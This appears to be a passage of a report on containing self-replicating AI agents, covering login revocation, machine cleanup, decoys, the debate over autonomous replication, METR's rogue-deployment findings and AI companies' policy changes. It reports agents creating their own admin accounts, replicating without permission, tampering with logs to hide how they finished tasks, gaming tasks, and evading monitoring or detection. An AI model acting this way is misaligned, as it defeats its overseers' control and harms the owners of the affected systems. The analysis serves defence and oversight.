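If the engineer's company cancels the coding agent's login, no instance can use it to rent another machine. Machines it has already rented will usually keep running, so somebody has to shut those down too. Cancelling the login will also stop any other program that uses it, which is a good reason to give each agent its own login. Defenders need to look for logins that agents have created for themselves as well, such as the 22 administrator accounts that OpenAI's staff found after the July attack.

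A model provider can stop a copy that has only identity files, wherever it is running, by refusing its requests, but it is hard to tell which requests to refuse. If the provider cut off every account flagged by the test described earlier, with 10 replicators among a million legitimate deployments, it would stop almost all the replicators but also cut off about 1,000 innocent customers. Slowing down the flagged accounts and asking their owners to confirm what they are running would do less damage.

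The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let US officials order AI companies to shut down models that endanger lives or the economy, according to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a Democrat who proposed it with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. Such an order could stop every copy that calls the model, but it would also disrupt the work of everyone else who uses it. It would do little about copies that run an open-weight model on stolen machines, because no company is running the model for them.

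### Cleaning machines

When copies run their own weights on other people's hardware, somebody has to find and clean each machine. If an owner erases a copy while the machine is still online and unpatched, the machine may be reinfected within hours, as many were by Code Red. It is safer to disconnect the machine, erase it, fix the flaw that let the copy in and change the passwords before reconnecting it.

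Zhou and Freeman expect a population on household devices to be especially hard to shut down because it would have no central point. Few people know how to clean a television box, and many would never notice that theirs was infected. But such copies may also be fragile. In the Anthropic test, the researchers had to spread one model over 15 boxes. If owners switch off 2% of boxes each day, the chance that all 15 stay on is

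0.98¹⁵ ≈ 0.74

so about a quarter of the groups would lose at least one box every day. Unless an agent could replace missing boxes quickly, ordinary household habits would do much of the defenders' work.

### Confirming that no copy remains

When the alarms stop, some copies may still be running. One way to look for them is to set up decoys, which are machines that appear vulnerable but have no legitimate use, so that anything trying to break into one is suspicious. Suppose a network has 10,000 machines, 100 of them decoys, and a surviving copy tries ten machines at random each day. In 30 days it makes 300 attempts, and the chance that it misses every decoy is

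0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A month of silence would therefore be fairly good evidence that no copy was still trying to spread on that network. Defenders can also watch for attempts to use cancelled logins, which may reveal a copy that hasn't detected the cancellation.

Both methods work best against unplanned expansion, because an agent that copies itself whenever it can has no reason to wait. They would miss a copy that was switched off, saved on a backup disk or deliberately staying inactive to avoid detection. For the coding agent, the company's list of running machines and its next few bills would be more useful than decoys, because the agent rents machines rather than breaking into them.

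Defenders cannot confirm that an open-weight model has disappeared, because people have saved the file on computers all over the world. They can only confirm that a particular lineage of copies has stopped running, and somebody could start another the next day.

### The dispute over survival and power

How much effort containment deserves depends on what the copies would do if it failed. In a widely discussed post, *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) argued that once somebody releases or leaks a model that can earn enough to survive and reproduce, and can adapt to avoid shutdown, it will probably be too late to stop it. By then, in Segerie's view, its weights will be on file-sharing networks, and copies could hibernate on private computers. Shutting down the Internet to stop them would eventually starve cities that depend on it for supplies,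 and the agent would need to survive in only one place to spread again.

Segerie gave a 60% chance that a self-replicating agent that had become good at hiding and resisting shutdown would start a gradual, irreversible loss of control. The main reason was that selection would favour copies that preserved themselves and competed with people for resources. Segerie expected early versions to be "very dumb" and thought people could probably stop them if they caused too much disruption.

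The main reply to the post called ARA "just not a very compelling threat model". The commenter argued that escaped agents would live at the fringes of society and have to fight constant attempts to shut them down. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve themselves as fast as the leading AI companies improve their models, with far less computing power. If they grew large enough to spend serious money, they would attract the police. Meanwhile, people would deliberately give millions of other AI systems sensitive work, including the development of new AI, and a misaligned system doing that work could cause more damage. The commenter made an exception for superintelligent agents, and added that ARA began as a benchmark, something easy to measure that roughly tracks other dangers.

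Others in the discussion defended the narrower claim that agents of roughly human ability might be very hard to remove completely. Graphics processors are scattered around the world, and some companies rent them out with few questions. Agents could divide themselves into dozens of separate cells, so that finding one would not expose the rest. Human criminal networks have used similar methods to survive determined efforts to eliminate them. But the person who made this argument in most detail did not expect such agents to obtain even 5% of the world's graphics processors, or to take over.

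The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because agents can be hard to eradicate and still have little power. Segerie's argument is stronger for weights than for running agents. Nobody can delete every copy of a popular open-weight model, but a copy does nothing until someone runs it. Defenders may be able to keep the number of running copies very low even if they can never get it to zero.

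Experiments since then support the sceptics on computing power. Two million hijacked household devices would produce about as much text as 40 data-centre chips, according to the estimate reported earlier. Nvidia shipped at least 15 million such chips in four years, so the whole network would be equivalent to fewer than three of every million chips shipped. An agent with that little computing power could not keep up with a leading AI company, but it could still send a great many fraudulent messages.

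One remaining disagreement is whether escaped agents could undermine a government effort to slow AI development by continuing to improve themselves. The sceptic expected that governments able to coordinate a slowdown could also coordinate to throttle escaped agents. Another participant replied that throttling would reduce the risk without eliminating it, because cutting the agents off completely might be harder than slowing development. That participant guessed that powerful AI systems in the wild could make a serious slowdown 20% less likely to work. Throttling seems plausible for agents in data centres but less so for those on devices in people's homes.

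### Disruption, crime and loss of control

"Harm" covers at least three outcomes in this dispute, and they require very different things of an agent.

Disruption is the harm that requires the least of the agents. They can overload networks, fill up disks or take over machines that a hospital needs, even if they have no goal and don't survive for long. The Slammer worm reached most of its victims within ten minutes. Containment that starts after the first alarm may be too late to prevent this kind of harm, so patches and limits set in advance are more valuable.

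Crime by these agents requires copies that keep working for weeks and a way to collect the proceeds. METR found no decisive barrier to this in 2024. A criminal who profits from the copies will try to replace them as defenders remove them, which makes *R* harder to reduce. Police have nobody to arrest if the agents have no operator.

The law is also unclear about who should pay for the harm. As Liu reports, Paul Ohm, a Georgetown University law professor, told the senators that criminal statutes usually depend on proving human intent. The court that upheld Robert Morris's conviction required proof only that he had intended the unauthorised access, but if an agent escapes by accident, nobody may have intended even that. Ohm urged lawmakers to consider strict liability, which does not require proof of fault, when agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. The day before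 the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law over the attack on Hugging Face. The group wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

Lasting loss of control is the hardest harm for the agents to cause, because they would have to survive every attempt to remove them and also become so powerful, or so important to the people who use them, that nobody could reverse the situation. An agent that only spreads is far from this. It could get closer if selection produced more capable copies, as Segerie fears, or if developers kept releasing stronger open-weight models for it to switch to. Switching to stronger models seems the more likely route in the next few years, because developers are already releasing them.

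### Unauthorised copies inside AI companies

The sceptics' more direct route starts inside an AI company, where agents already have access to computing power and model development. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined this possibility at four AI companies. METR uses "rogue deployment" to mean a set of agents that run autonomously without people's knowledge or permission. An agent that starts another instance of itself in this way on the company's machines has both created a rogue deployment and replicated itself.

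According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but they could not hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep it going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust deployments to become "substantially more plausible in the coming months".

According to 80,000 Hours, "minimal" means that an agent could probably get about as much computing power as the employee it worked for, set up machines to run agents, and hide this from casual supervision. At Anthropic, that much computing power might be enough to run about one copy of an existing leading model. Expanding further would be much harder, because the agent would have to keep its logins working, create backups and communicate with them, and keep bills, cloud records and network logs consistent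 with one another. The METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misaligned model expected the company to catch such a model within days or at most weeks.

Poor judgement held the agents back more than a lack of technical skill. The researcher wrote descriptions of 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for subverting Anthropic's monitoring, and the company's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. In a separate test of earning money, Opus 4.7 had four days, $5,000 and internet access, and made nothing in any of four runs.

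The motive METR identified is much closer to expansion than to strategic planning. Agents often broke rules to finish hard tasks, or to appear to have finished them, and extra computing power would help them do so. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

METR assumes a high-priority effort in its conclusion about shutdown and an active investigation in its conclusion about hiding. A company that dismissed the extra machines as a forgotten experiment would give a small deployment much longer to grow.

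#### Later assessments

METR planned to repeat the exercise later in 2026 but does not seem to have published a second round by early December. The July attack provided some evidence in the meantime. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together without permission for days, coordinating better than the spring findings might have suggested. METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators that the agents had tried to interfere with logs to hide how they had completed their tasks. But OpenAI was able to deactivate the main model involved, so the attack does not contradict METR's conclusion about shutdown.

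In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judged its models unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but listed the possibility that they are stronger than it believes as a limitation of the report. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for speeding up AI research.

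Days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, according to the filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The threshold concerns a doubling of the pace at which AI improves, not replication directly, but it affects both sides of the dispute over harm. Faster progress inside companies would leave an escaped copy with fixed weights further behind, but it would also make the next model to escape more capable than the last.

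### What the companies' policies require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary set of safety rules first published in September 2023, once made stricter safeguards automatic for a model that showed "early signs of autonomous self-replication ability", as quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*.

In October 2024 Anthropic turned this trigger into a checkpoint that would prompt further tests and faster preparation of safeguards. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic made the change because it had decided that the abilities it first had in mind did not call for the stricter standard. It had chosen ARA partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats.

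The new checkpoint hardly mentioned replication. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model reaches the checkpoint by completing a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. The policy mentions autonomous replication in brackets, as an example of another ability that might deserve similar attention. A critic complained in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that, apart from this note, the 2024 policy did not address models copying themselves out of the company. The old policy used the term "containment", which covered both escape and theft, while the new one referred only to security.

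Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.0 has no threshold for replication. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes positions, and automated research. Anthropic gave general reasons for the rewrite, arguing that one developer pausing alone could let the least careful companies set the pace, and that it could not yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold. The July version, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December, has no replication threshold either.

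Some of the policy's requirements would help against unauthorised copies. Anthropic says it has now met the policy's threshold for automated research, for which it plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour. Such logs would make it harder for an agent to start an extra instance inside the company without leaving a record.

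OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. It had previously tracked replication as part of a broader category called model autonomy, and risks in tracked categories require safeguards once they reach set thresholds. In its revised framework, OpenAI made autonomous replication and adaptation a research category, a label it uses for risks that could cause severe harm but do not yet meet its criteria for tracking.

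After the Palisade experiment in May 2026, the commentary site Live in the Future criticised these decisions, pointing out that neither company had a safety trigger for replication. It wrote that three months after Anthropic dropped its threshold, Palisade had proved that "Anthropic's own model could do it four out of five times". This overstates the result, because Claude Opus 4.6 installed copies of Qwen, not of itself. The site does acknowledge that the test favoured the attacker.

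A threshold for Claude could not prevent anyone from copying Qwen. Protecting Claude's weights addresses the risk that Claude will escape, but the risk that Claude will spread other models calls for better refusals and better monitoring of how customers use it. Anthropic could not tell from a single trigger for "self-replication" which of these safeguards to strengthen.

Still, the critics have a point that some level of replication skill should trigger stricter rules, even though Anthropic had a reasonable case in 2024 that the modest skills it first tested for did not justify them. In October 2026 its own researchers warned that small models might be months away from replicating on cheap devices. A company could at least commit in advance to what it would do if one of its models found its own targets on a well-defended network, set up copies that kept running without outside help, and repeated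 this over several generations.
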